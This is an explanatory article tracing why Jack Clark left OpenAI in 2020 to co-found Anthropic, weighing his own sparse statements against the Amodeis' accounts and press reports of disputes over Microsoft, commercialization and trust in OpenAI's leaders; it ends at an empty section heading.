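# Why Jack Clark left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, in his own words and others'

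## Who is Jack Clark, and how did he come to leave OpenAI?

Jack Clark is a British former journalist and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. He worked from 2016 to 2020 at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and his last role there was policy director. He left in December 2020, around the same time as Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, Amodei's sister Daniela and several of their colleagues. The group started Anthropic in 2021. Clark has talked about the move many times since, as have the colleagues who left with him, people at OpenAI and reporters who cover both companies. Most of their accounts refer to a few events at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020.

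Clark comes from Brighton and has a background in the humanities, according to the economist Tyler Cowen's introduction to *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Clark writes on his website that he used to report on distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for publications ranging from The Register, a British technology news site, to Bloomberg Businessweek. Since 2016 he has written Import AI, a newsletter on AI research and policy that he keeps separate from his employers.

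Clark wanted to cover AI before his editors did. In "Building Anthropic", a discussion among Anthropic's founders recorded in December 2024, he remembers drawing graphs in 2014 of the rising scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and failing to get stories about them published. A year later he wanted to write about Nvidia because so many AI papers had begun to mention its chips, and Bloomberg thought that was mad too. In 2016 he told his editor, Alistair Barr, that he was leaving for OpenAI. In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, Barr recalls answering that this was a terrible idea. OpenAI was a nonprofit less than a year old, with little direction that Barr could see and no obvious income beyond what Elon Musk might give it. Clark offered to stay at Bloomberg as a full-time AI reporter for double his salary, knowing that it would refuse, and then resigned.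 At OpenAI he handled strategy and communications before he took over policy.

### How OpenAI changed

The nonprofit Clark joined ran into money problems. Training large neural networks takes enormous computing power, and Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI was at a disadvantage against corporate laboratories even with a $1 billion endowment. Many of those laboratories belong to companies that own their data centres and do not pay market rates for server time. Musk, the biggest early donor, had also cut back his commitment in early 2018 and left the board. OpenAI attributed this to a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work.

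On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new structure. Most of the staff, about 100 people, would work for OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investment and give employees equity. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. "Everyone was aware", Clark told TechCrunch, because OpenAI had been talking to the people involved for more than a year, so the change did not take him by surprise.

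In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in the announcement that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (OpenAI, 2019). Instead, OpenAI would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for commercializing it.

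That position lasted about a year. In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, its most powerful language model at the time. Soon afterwards it introduced an API, a paid interface that lets outside programs send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) called the API "our first commercial product".

### GPT-2 and the people who released it

The release of GPT-2 first tied Clark to his later co-founders. It began a few weeks before OpenAI announced its new structure and lasted through most of 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It wrote coherent paragraphs, and about half its samples were reasonable on subjects common in its training data. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced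 the model and the company's decision not to publish it in full, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse or to impersonate others. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions and leaving time between releases to watch for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI put out a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In the meantime, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions and monitored online forums for signs of abuse. It saw people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found no sign that they had the skill or the plans to do much.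 It could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are harder to observe. By then the case for withholding the model had also weakened, because students outside OpenAI had replicated it.

In the founders' discussion, Clark says his part in this began in an airport in England, where he was using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Dario Amodei that it worked and might have huge policy implications. Amodei more or less replied "yes". Another founder remembers GPT-2's release as the first time they worked together. Clark says the group did one "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" together and then a much larger one, Anthropic.

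These are memories told among friends in a company video nearly six years later, but documents from 2019 support them. The February announcement lists both Amodeis and Clark among its seven authors. Clark and Amanda Askell, another future Anthropic employee, also co-wrote the May update and the November report. The other founders came in by a more technical route. Clark says that after GPT-2 the same people kept coming together to work on the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power, data and parameters, and then on GPT-3. Amodei calls them the "blob of people that were making things work". According to Chris Olah, a founder who works on the inner workings of neural networks, OpenAI's safety team did the scaling research because its members thought forecasting progress would get people to take safety seriously. So the group that left had built OpenAI's most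 capable models and had also publicly expressed concern about them.

### What Clark was arguing in 2020

Two sources show Clark's public position in his last year at OpenAI. They are a long interview on Gradient Dissent, the podcast of the software company Weights & Biases, recorded during the pandemic, and an April 2020 paper by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The interview is the better guide to Clark's own views because he is 24th of the paper's 59 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution, and most of them do not necessarily endorse all of it, according to a footnote.

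The paper starts from the complaint that AI companies had published many ethics principles, but nobody could force them to keep these principles and outsiders could rarely tell whether they did. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning falsifiable statements that others can test against evidence. Their ten recommendations include a task force on third-party auditing, bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, the sharing of AI incidents, and public funding of computing power for academics. They thought better verification would reduce the pressure to cut corners for a competitive edge, but wrote that governments and standards bodies also had to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

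Clark put the same point more bluntly in Weights & Biases' *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*. He argued that a company that says it values safety is like a politician on the campaign trail, because listeners have to take the claim on trust. If the company invites strangers to hunt for bias in its system and then pays an outside auditor to examine it, listeners can look at the results. Clark hoped that organizations would try such mechanisms over the next year or two, and said OpenAI would try at least a couple. He was also, "for lack of a better word", lobbying governments to give academics cloud computing credits so that people outside the big labs could check the labs' work.

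Asked for the odds of an AI apocalypse, Clark said 50 percent, but he explained that he meant the chance of things going badly once large autonomous systems were already misbehaving, because governments were so poor at handling crises. He found a total apocalypse "a little fantastical", partly because robots were still so bad. He expected many accidents, happening fast and at large scale, much as automated trading causes trouble on stock markets without bringing them down. He thought society had almost no way of knowing where these accidents would occur, and he wanted something like weather forecasting for AI.

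He had partly changed his mind about GPT-2. He said OpenAI had made "a classic error" by judging its current model by the models it expected to follow. Misuse turned out to be rare. He would still release a model in stages, but would study its biases and possible abuses before the first stage instead of between stages. (He returned to GPT-2 in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) recommended in *GPT-2 five years later*.) He also thought that AI researchers could not keep putting everything online at once, and that by 2025 cloud companies and governments would have to decide together which capabilities to make available to everyone. As one option, he suggested that a developer could keep the model and control the services through which people use it, which is roughly what an API does. Judging by this interview, Clark had no objection in principle in 2020 to the form of OpenAI's first product.

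In the interview, Clark already distinguished between what he could say for OpenAI and what he could say for himself. He was alarmed by how cheap it was becoming to recognize the same pedestrian across different cameras, and he feared that the technique would help even liberal governments slide into surveillance. He said it would not help for OpenAI to warn of this, which was "sort of the wrong message", but he could write about it now and then in his newsletter.

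### The departure, step by step

At a meeting in December 2020, OpenAI staff learned that Dario Amodei was leaving. Amodei thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and told colleagues that everyone in the field shared a duty to work together. OpenAI made the news public on December 29, in the notice that also described the API as its first commercial product. According to the notice, Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably involve more research and less product development. Altman wished Amodei and "his co-founders" well. In the same notice, OpenAI put research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati.

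The notice did not mention Clark. He and Olah each announced their departures on Twitter. Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion thread about the notice, used posts and LinkedIn profiles to work out who else had left. Departures continued into February 2021. Some people who left that winter did not go to Anthropic. The thread mentions Paul Christiano, who led a team working on AI alignment, and Jacob Jackson, who had his own project.

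Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that it registered in California on February 3, after incorporating in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. AI Business noted that such a company must report to its stockholders on that purpose every other year, but that no outsider audits or certifies the result. This arrangement fits awkwardly with the paper Clark had put his name to a year earlier.

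Anthropic launched on May 28, 2021, announcing that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Dario Amodei was chief executive and Daniela Amodei was president. The company planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power and aimed to make large models more reliable, easier to interpret and easier to steer. Dario Amodei expected to focus on research "in the immediate term" and deploy systems later.

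### Seven founders or eleven employees?

Accounts of the departure give different numbers because they count different groups. AI Business counted eleven former OpenAI employees on Anthropic's staff in June 2021. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the number at around 12 "other" alumni in the same week. Barr and most later writers use seven, which counts only the founders.

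| Person | Left OpenAI | Among AI Business's eleven | Among the seven founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | December 2020 | yes | yes |
| Daniela Amodei | December 2020 | yes | yes |
| Jack Clark | December 2020 | yes | yes |
| Chris Olah | December 2020 | no | yes |
| Jared Kaplan | 2020 | no | yes |
| Tom Brown | winter 2020–21 | yes | yes |
| Sam McCandlish | winter 2020–21 | yes | yes |
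| Ben Mann | winter 2020–21 | yes | no |
| Tom Henighan | winter 2020–21 | yes | no |
| Nicholas Joseph | January 2021 | yes | no |
| Amanda Askell | February 2021 | yes | no |
| Catherine Olsson | no date found | yes | no |
| Kamal Ndousse | no date found | yes | no |

AI Business left out the founders Olah and Kaplan, probably because it worked from public staff listings. Kaplan is a slightly odd case in any count of people who left OpenAI. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's leadership for The Information, shows all seven founders leaving OpenAI in 2020, but in the founders' discussion Kaplan describes himself as a physics professor who could have remained one.

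Anthropic's co-founders can be counted as seven or eight. On October 26, 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found seven co-founders in it with about 240 million shares each, and Euronews' *Meet the Anthropic founders whose fortunes could grow by billions* (2026) used the same count. Mann is not one of the seven, although he left OpenAI that same winter. Dina (2026) reported on the omission in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, and Anthropic responded that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

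## What reasons has Clark given for leaving?

Clark has said very little about why he left OpenAI, though he has said a good deal about what Anthropic is for. He announced the move twice in Import AI, in January and May 2021, and didn't name anything at OpenAI that he objected to either time. In 2024, an Anthropic founder said something that sounds like an explanation, that by 2020 the group had to act or reach a "point of no return", but it is not clear that the founder was Clark.

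Most of Clark's statements describe the new company's purpose, which does not by itself explain why he left OpenAI. For example, wanting to measure AI systems would explain his exit only if he could not measure them well enough at OpenAI, and he has not said that he couldn't.

### The newsletter notices of 2021

Clark first announced his departure in *Import AI 230* on January 4, 2021, six days after OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. He wrote, "I've moved on from OpenAI to work on something new with some colleagues", and added that it would be a while before he had much to say about it.

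He said he would keep researching how to assess AI systems and working on policy "at a range of organizations", and that Import AI would continue. He would also soon announce the 2021 report of the AI Index, a Stanford project he co-chaired that charts AI progress. He did not say who the colleagues were, what they were going to build, or why he was leaving.

In his 2020 podcast interview, Clark had described the newsletter as the place where he could write things that would be the wrong message coming from OpenAI, so the newsletter itself didn't keep him from explaining his departure. But in early January he had no company to show anyone, and Anthropic did not launch until the end of May. Someone with an unannounced project and friends still at the old firm has ordinary reasons to keep a notice short, so I wouldn't take his silence as evidence for or against a quarrel.

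Clark gave a second notice of his departure in *Import AI 251* on May 31, 2021, three days after Anthropic's launch. He told readers that he had left OpenAI in December and had since co-founded Anthropic with "my most treasured colleagues and collaborators". He said he had been thinking about AI policy, measuring and assessing AI systems, and "how to contribute to the ...". He then advertised for technical people to measure Anthropic's systems and help give governments more information about AI, and invited anyone with a "particularly crazy high-impact idea" about policy to email him.

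By "multi-polar", Clark seems to have meant that many organizations and countries were training large generative models. In the next item of the same issue, under the line "The multi-polar generative model era arrives", he reported that the South Korean company Naver had built HyperCLOVA, a GPT-3-style language model with 204 billion parameters. He listed it alongside a Chinese model of about 200 billion parameters, smaller ones in Russia and France, and an attempt by a group called Eleuther to make an open-source GPT-3. This was about a year after OpenAI had introduced GPT-3. A reader who knew about Clark's departure might instead take the word as a comment that OpenAI should not have the field to itself. The spread of these models could be a reason to start another laboratory and run it carefully, but it is hardly a reason to leave OpenAI.

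The rest of the May agenda also dated from Clark's time at OpenAI, where he had pushed for outside audits and for something like weather forecasting for AI. In the May issue he also asked readers to comment on a scheme for classifying AI systems. He co-chaired this project for the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, and had worked on it for a year and a half, so he started while he was still OpenAI's policy director. He wanted some public knowledge about AI that the private sector had not entirely defined.

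Even the January issue has a long item on measurement. Google's system had scored 90 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests from early 2019 that was meant to be hard, passing the human baseline of 89.8 in under two years. Clark asked how anyone would know what further progress meant, and called for harder tests.

He continued this programme after he left OpenAI. The notices are good evidence of what he meant to do at Anthropic, but they don't explain why he and his colleagues needed a new company to do it.

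### "An AI deployment company"

Clark's only direct written comparison of the two companies is in his biography on *Things will be weird. Be not afraid*, the page that introduces his newsletter, Import AI, to new subscribers. He calls himself a co-founder of Anthropic, "an AI safety and research company", and a former policy director of OpenAI, "an AI deployment company".

The page has no date. It must be later than Anthropic's public launch in May 2021, and its phrase about Anthropic nearly matches one in the heading of that month's notice. But the wording could come from any year since, so it can't show what Clark thought of OpenAI when he left.

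It is still a pointed label, since OpenAI published GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 while Clark was there, and a neutral description would mention research. The label also doesn't fit the nonprofit he joined, which had nothing to sell until his last year there. If Clark chose the words carefully, he thought the main difference between his two employers was that OpenAI put AI systems into use and Anthropic studied how to make them safe. That would match OpenAI's announcement in December 2020, when the company said it expected the departing group to do more research and less product development.

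I would put limited weight on it, though. The same biography says Clark was "the world's only neural network reporter" at Bloomberg, so he is partly joking. He doesn't connect the label to his decision to leave, and in 2020 he had suggested a form of deployment much like OpenAI's API. The contrast is also weaker now that Anthropic sells access to Claude on a very large scale.

### Who said "point of no return"?

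The remark that best explains the timing of the exit comes from the founders' discussion that Anthropic recorded in December 2024. They were discussing why they started a company when none of them had wanted to, and one said they could not carry on where they were. Another then brought up GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which everyone present had worked on in some way, and said "we could see it in front of us in 2020". This speaker felt that they would hit "the point of no return" unless they acted soon and together, and that they had to act "to have any ability to change the environment".

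The full transcript has no speaker names. A shorter transcript of Anthropic's video labels the speakers, and Speaker A is plainly Clark, because he remembers trying to interview Dario Amodei at a conference in 2015 and having to deal with Google's press office. But this transcript omits the part of the conversation that contains the remark. The lines around the remark suggest that Daniela Amodei spoke just before it, so it is probably not hers, but that still leaves Clark and several others.

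Clark's descriptions of himself are weak evidence that he was not the founder who could see it all coming in 2020. He told Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and became an optimist only through "repeated beatings over the head of scale". But he was drawing graphs of rapid AI progress in 2014, and a person can be right about the direction and still too cautious about the speed. The remark is best credited to an unidentified founder.

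If Clark said this, his reason for acting in 2020 and as a group was that the models were improving predictably and the chance to influence how people built them was running out. That explains more than either newsletter notice does, but not what was wrong with OpenAI. "The environment" might mean the whole AI industry or the conditions the group worked under, and the remark is a complaint about their employer only if it means the second. The speaker was also recalling events four years later, when everyone in the room knew that the bet on scaling had paid off. In his public interview in 2020, Clark did not say that the chance to influence AI development was running out.

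In the lines that are certainly his, Clark describes how the group came together, from the release of GPT-2 to the founding of Anthropic. This shared history helps explain why he left with these particular people, but not why he left, since it could just as well have kept them all at OpenAI.

### Interviews since then

Clark has probably explained his reasons in public at greater length than his newsletter shows. The episode notes for his interview on Big Technology Podcast list "Why Clark and others from OpenAI founded Anthropic" as one of 15 topics, but they do not summarize his answer. The notes are undated. They also list Anthropic's partnership with Amazon, which began in September 2023, so the interview probably took place then or later.

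The better-known interviews of 2025 and 2026 add little about Clark's departure. Cowen mentioned OpenAI when he introduced Clark in March 2025 but never asked why he had left, and Clark didn't bring it up. The music producer Rick Rubin interviewed Clark for nearly two hours that June on his podcast, Tetragrammaton. The show notes for the episode, *Jack Clark* (2025), describe his work on strategy, communications and policy at OpenAI and then his work at Anthropic, but don't cover the move between them.

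In early 2026 interviewers mostly asked Clark about AI agents and jobs. The summary published with The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026) lists OpenAI only in connection with coding tools. Klein asked how Anthropic had reacted as its models began to show behaviour it had worried about. Clark replied that the capabilities and some of the risks were appearing "roughly on schedule". His answer defended the company's forecasts, but it hardly explains why he left OpenAI five years earlier.

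Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, came closer when he pressed Clark on why private companies should build such a dangerous technology at all. Clark could naturally have answered by discussing his departure, since he had left a company controlled by a nonprofit to start one that was not. Instead, he compared AI to a factory that can produce anything and talked about how companies and governments should divide the work. The introduction to *Inside Anthropic*, a conversation presented by the investment site Top1000funds, previews Clark's view of the company's commercial and ethical trade-offs but does not mention OpenAI.

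Odd Lots' *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, recorded on June 17, 2026, includes Clark's reason for an earlier resignation. Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts and a former colleague of Clark's at Bloomberg, read out a private exchange from August 2, 2016, in which he asked whether Clark was leaving the company. Clark said yes, he would announce it publicly soon, and he planned to spend a couple of months studying AI properly. He said that "AI is more important than anything else", so he felt it best to optimize for that.

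Clark gave this reason when he left Bloomberg and has repeated it for years. In the founders' discussion, he remembers reading AI papers at work, printing more to read at home, and thinking that something "completely crazy" was happening. We have nothing comparable in his own words about why he left OpenAI. He evidently doesn't mind explaining a career move, which makes his brevity about this one more noticeable, though leaving a newsroom for a new field is easier to explain than leaving an AI company to compete with it.

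Clark also had an easy chance to criticize OpenAI when he appeared on Odd Lots. Weisenthal counted OpenAI among the White House's friends, described Anthropic as "liberal-coded", and asked whether politics explained the government's treatment of Anthropic. Clark said that Anthropic tried to tell the truth about what it saw, and "sometimes that differentiates us from others". When asked again, he said he couldn't speak to it. He then said that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a letter calling for better screening of gene synthesis. The interview otherwise mentions OpenAI as the place where he began to learn that scaling works better than he expects.

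When Weisenthal suggested that Clark saw himself as one of the shepherds of a technology that was coming anyway, Clark agreed that this was part of it. He said "a variety of companies and countries" were building AI, and by default only the builders would understand it. He saw his job as getting data out to everyone else. Apart from the job title, this is consistent with his views in May 2021.

### How the statements fit together

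Clark has said little about why he left. In the two notices, the biography and the lines that are certainly his in the founders' discussion, he never gives Altman, the Microsoft investment, the capped-profit structure or the API as a reason for leaving. He does not deny that they mattered, and we cannot tell from his silence whether he was being discreet or had no strong complaint.

Clark's later statements add detail to his earlier ones. In May 2021 he gave the month he left, the company's name and a purpose, none of which he had mentioned in January. In 2024 he added the group's history. If the "point of no return" remark is his, it adds the only known reason he left when he did.

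Clark's emphasis has changed over time, but not in a steady direction. In 2021 he wrote mainly about measurement and informing governments. In the biography he contrasted safety with deployment, and in 2024 he talked about old colleagues. By 2026 he had returned to measurement and information. The biography is undated, so these accounts can't all be put in order. His audience explains much of the difference, since in May 2021 he was recruiting people to measure AI systems, while in December 2024 he was reminiscing with friends on camera.

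I found no real contradiction, but the two notices differ on the order of events. In the January notice, Clark had left "to work on something new", so the project came first. In May he wrote that he had been thinking about policy and measurement since leaving, and that he had co-founded Anthropic "as part of that", as if the company had grown out of months of reflection. The January version is more reliable, because OpenAI's December announcement already mentioned Amodei's "co-founders". The May version looks like loose wording in a short update.

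## What do the other people involved say?

Clark's colleagues have explained the departure far more often than he has, and they emphasize different reasons. OpenAI cited a preference for research over products. Dario and Daniela Amodei usually talk about a shared plan for making AI safe, and by 2026 Dario was also saying publicly that he had not trusted the people he left. Reporters citing unnamed sources have given Microsoft's money and a long quarrel with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as further reasons. Almost all of this concerns Dario's reasons, and we can only guess how far Clark shared them.

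### OpenAI: research against product

OpenAI explained the departures in half a sentence of its December 2020 notice, saying it expected the new project to focus "less on product development and more on research". It attributed this to the people leaving ("they tell us") and did not say what they had disliked.

Much of the rest of the notice is about safety. Altman insisted that OpenAI's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had never been stronger. Mira Murati, who was taking over research and product, argued that putting models carefully into products was how the company would learn to deploy them safely. Both were defending OpenAI on safety, though nobody in the notice criticizes it. In his quoted farewell, Dario Amodei told colleagues "We share the same goal". Neither side had much to gain from making a dispute public that week, so the notice is weak evidence about the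 cause of the departures.

Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal investigation of March 2026, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, gives some support to OpenAI's summary. Hagey reports that Dario spent part of his last weeks at OpenAI writing a long memo about two types of AI company. "Market" companies, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling products. A "public-good" company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Dario thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, so he wanted a different balance that still left room for products.

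Altman and Brockman have added little on the record since. Both companies' history came up in court in May 2026, when Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins went to trial. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman rejected testimony portraying him as dishonest and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". But Murati testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She was chief technology officer by then, so this happened after the Anthropic group had left. Neither Altman nor Brockman appears to have given a sworn account of the 2020 exit.

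Brockman's theory of the split comes from Hagey's reporting, not from a public statement. In 2016 he argued about AI with Dario and Holden Karnofsky, who was Daniela's fiancé and later joined OpenAI's board. Brockman said the people building AI had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. The other two doubted it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views, and Dario preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later came to see this disagreement as the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

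Clark has something in common with both sides. His newsletter and his wish to get data out to everyone are close to Brockman's position, but he also briefs governments and had doubts in 2020 about publishing everything at once.

### The Amodeis: safety, a shared bet and trust

Daniela and Dario gave their first long joint account in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022). The transcript does not label the speakers, but the researcher Andy Matuschak identifies them in his public notes, *Anthropic AI* (2023). Daniela said the founders wanted "to make a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed closely on AI research and safety. Dario said they had already been making this bet at OpenAI, "within a larger organization", but had concluded that it would be better to have a company devoted entirely to it, which could make all its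 strategic decisions with that bet in mind.

He described the bet as "scaling plus safety". The group expected larger models to keep getting more capable and wanted to do safety research directly on them. One of the siblings compared a large model to an office or a computing cluster, something an AI lab needs whatever its aims, and said that what people do on top of the model determines whether it goes in a good or bad direction. On this account, the problem with OpenAI was that other people also had a say in its strategy.

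Dario told much the same story in a July 2023 interview, which Fortune published that September as *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI believed two things more strongly than most people there: that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that scaling alone would not give them good values, so alignment or safety work was also needed. The group also trusted each other and wanted to work together. Fortune introduced the interview as being about his "concerns with OpenAI", but in his answer he suggested only that most colleagues held these beliefs less strongly, and did not directly criticize the company.

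By June 2026 he was blunter. In a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, reported by Business Today, he asked why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He was at peace with each side doing things its own way, and thought results in the market and in public opinion would matter more than "any drama about why who left what". Business Today's summary mentions safety and governance, but its quotes from him are about vision and trust.

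In 2023 Dario spoke of trusting the people who left with him, while in 2026 he spoke of not trusting the people he left behind. The distrust was probably an old reason that he disclosed more fully as the rivalry became open. Hagey and other reporters trace his suspicions back to his time at OpenAI, and the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman drew on years of Dario's private notes, according to the Generative AI Newsletter.

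Daniela has been more consistent. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), she said, "We were running towards something versus running away from something". She said the founders wanted a company with safety and responsibility at the forefront, and that it was easier to create one outside OpenAI. Later she described the mood at OpenAI as "it's not quite this". She gave a research programme as the reason in 2022 and a set of values in 2026, without criticizing anyone either time. One might expect that shift as Anthropic grew from a small laboratory into a large business.

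Daniela said at Stanford that she thought each of the other co-founders had reported to her or Dario at OpenAI. If she remembers correctly, Clark was following someone he had worked for, and he could have had a good reason to leave even if he had no grievance of his own.

### Duty, and a founder who did not want to leave

The most varied first-hand reasons come from the founders' discussion of December 2024. In Anthropic's recording, one founder says none of them wanted to found a company and "We just felt like it was our duty", and others agree at once. That sense of duty explains why they were willing to put up with running a company, but people who feel a duty to improve AI can still disagree about where to do it.

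Daniela came closer to giving a reason for leaving. She said they "couldn't keep doing what we were doing at the place we were doing it". The attribution to her is fairly safe, because another speaker refers back to her shortly afterwards. Just before Daniela spoke, a founder said he had found the tech industry's attitudes alienating, and that unless you set up the company yourself, the same people repeat the same mistakes. This must be Dario, because Daniela credits him with the point. Jared Kaplan, the physics professor, gave a drier reason. He said AI was advancing rapidly and needed a lot of capital, and he wanted to build an institution with people he trusted.

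Another founder had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could focus on safety, and said that over time it "maybe wasn't as good a fit". They still didn't want to leave, and didn't know whether more AI labs would be good for the world. After the group left, they argued "for a long time" for a nonprofit that would only do safety research. They went along partly because they trusted Dario and Daniela, and partly because the constraints seemed to require a company. They don't say what the constraints were, though Kaplan's remark about capital suggests one.

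The recording does not identify this founder. It can't be either Amodei, and the description of joining OpenAI to work on safety fits a researcher better than Clark, who went there to handle strategy and communications. Whoever it was, the remark is evidence against the simple account that seven people reached the same verdict on OpenAI and left. It also raises the question of whether adding another AI developer would do any good, which Clark didn't address in his 2021 notices.

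### Microsoft and commercialization

Reporters put Microsoft near the centre of the story from the start. When Anthropic launched in May 2021, the Financial Times wrote that the split followed "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment. The paper attributed this to two unnamed people familiar with the split, and Matuschak quotes the sentence. The disagreements came after the deal, but they may have been about Microsoft, the products OpenAI began to sell in 2020, or something else that the investment only made more urgent.

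Kevin Roose gave some details of the dispute in an Atlantic article of September 2026, for which he interviewed more than 150 people. 龙 summarized the article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Roose reports that Dario disliked the decision to commercialize OpenAI, which had promised to work free of any need for financial return. In the negotiations with Microsoft, he fought for a commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. The most likely way to honour that commitment was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so Dario wanted Microsoft to have no veto over an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. Dario considered this one of the times Altman had misled him.

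This complaint is as much about governance as about money, since it concerns who could stop OpenAI from keeping its promise. The Information also reports that, before GPT-3's training began, Dario's safety team worried the model might reach AGI, and that this worry delayed Microsoft's investment for months. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (Z Finance, 2026) includes a translation of the article.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Dario said it was false that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, although he acknowledged a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied that they had left over commercialization as such, and pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3. His objection was to how OpenAI went about it. That is compatible with Roose's details, and with the memo in which he kept a quarter of his ideal company for the market.

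### Distrust of Altman and Brockman

Hagey accepts that the founders left over safety but argues that power, credit and "personal wounds" mattered too. Her sources are current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Most are unnamed, and they describe a feud between rivals that were both preparing to go public, so the documents she quotes deserve more weight than the recollections.

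The first big quarrel was over money. In the fall of 2017, with Musk's support in doubt, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. Dario asked which ones, and Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Hagey reports that Dario thought this "tantamount to treason" and considered quitting.

According to 龙's summary, Roose reports that Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever planned an auction among governments, and cites five people with knowledge of the plan. IBTimes UK put the claim in a 2026 headline, *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West*. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had "never considered" selling AGI to any country. Roose also obtained a December 2017 email in which Dario, who then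 stayed at OpenAI for three years, warned that the plan would worsen an arms race and damage the company's moral legitimacy. The email is good evidence of how Dario understood the plan, but not of what Brockman intended.

According to Hagey, Dario stayed on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, which Altman promised him in 2018. Dario soon learned that Altman had also told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job. Dario then kept Brockman off the project that produced the GPT models. Daniela, who was co-leading it, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. There were smaller quarrels too. Dario was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. When Altman made Dario vice president of research in November 2019, Altman emailed the board that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't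 believe in".

A few months later, Altman accused Dario and Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis shouted at him. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucracy, and she rebutted it point by point. Near the end of the year, Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

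If Hagey has them right, those two conditions are the most specific reasons anyone has reported. Dario wanted more authority and no longer wanted to deal with one colleague, and OpenAI could not have met either condition by doing more safety research.

Roose also reports that during GPT-3's private test, Dario asked Altman for the list of approved customers and received one. Dario later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Altman came closest to answering this when he generally denied being dishonest at the Musk trial. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes that an internal investigation cleared Altman of similar accusations after OpenAI's board briefly removed him in 2023. That investigation dealt with a later crisis and does not settle what happened in 2020.

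Dario was not an easy colleague either. According to Z Finance's translation, he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research.

### Where Clark stands among them

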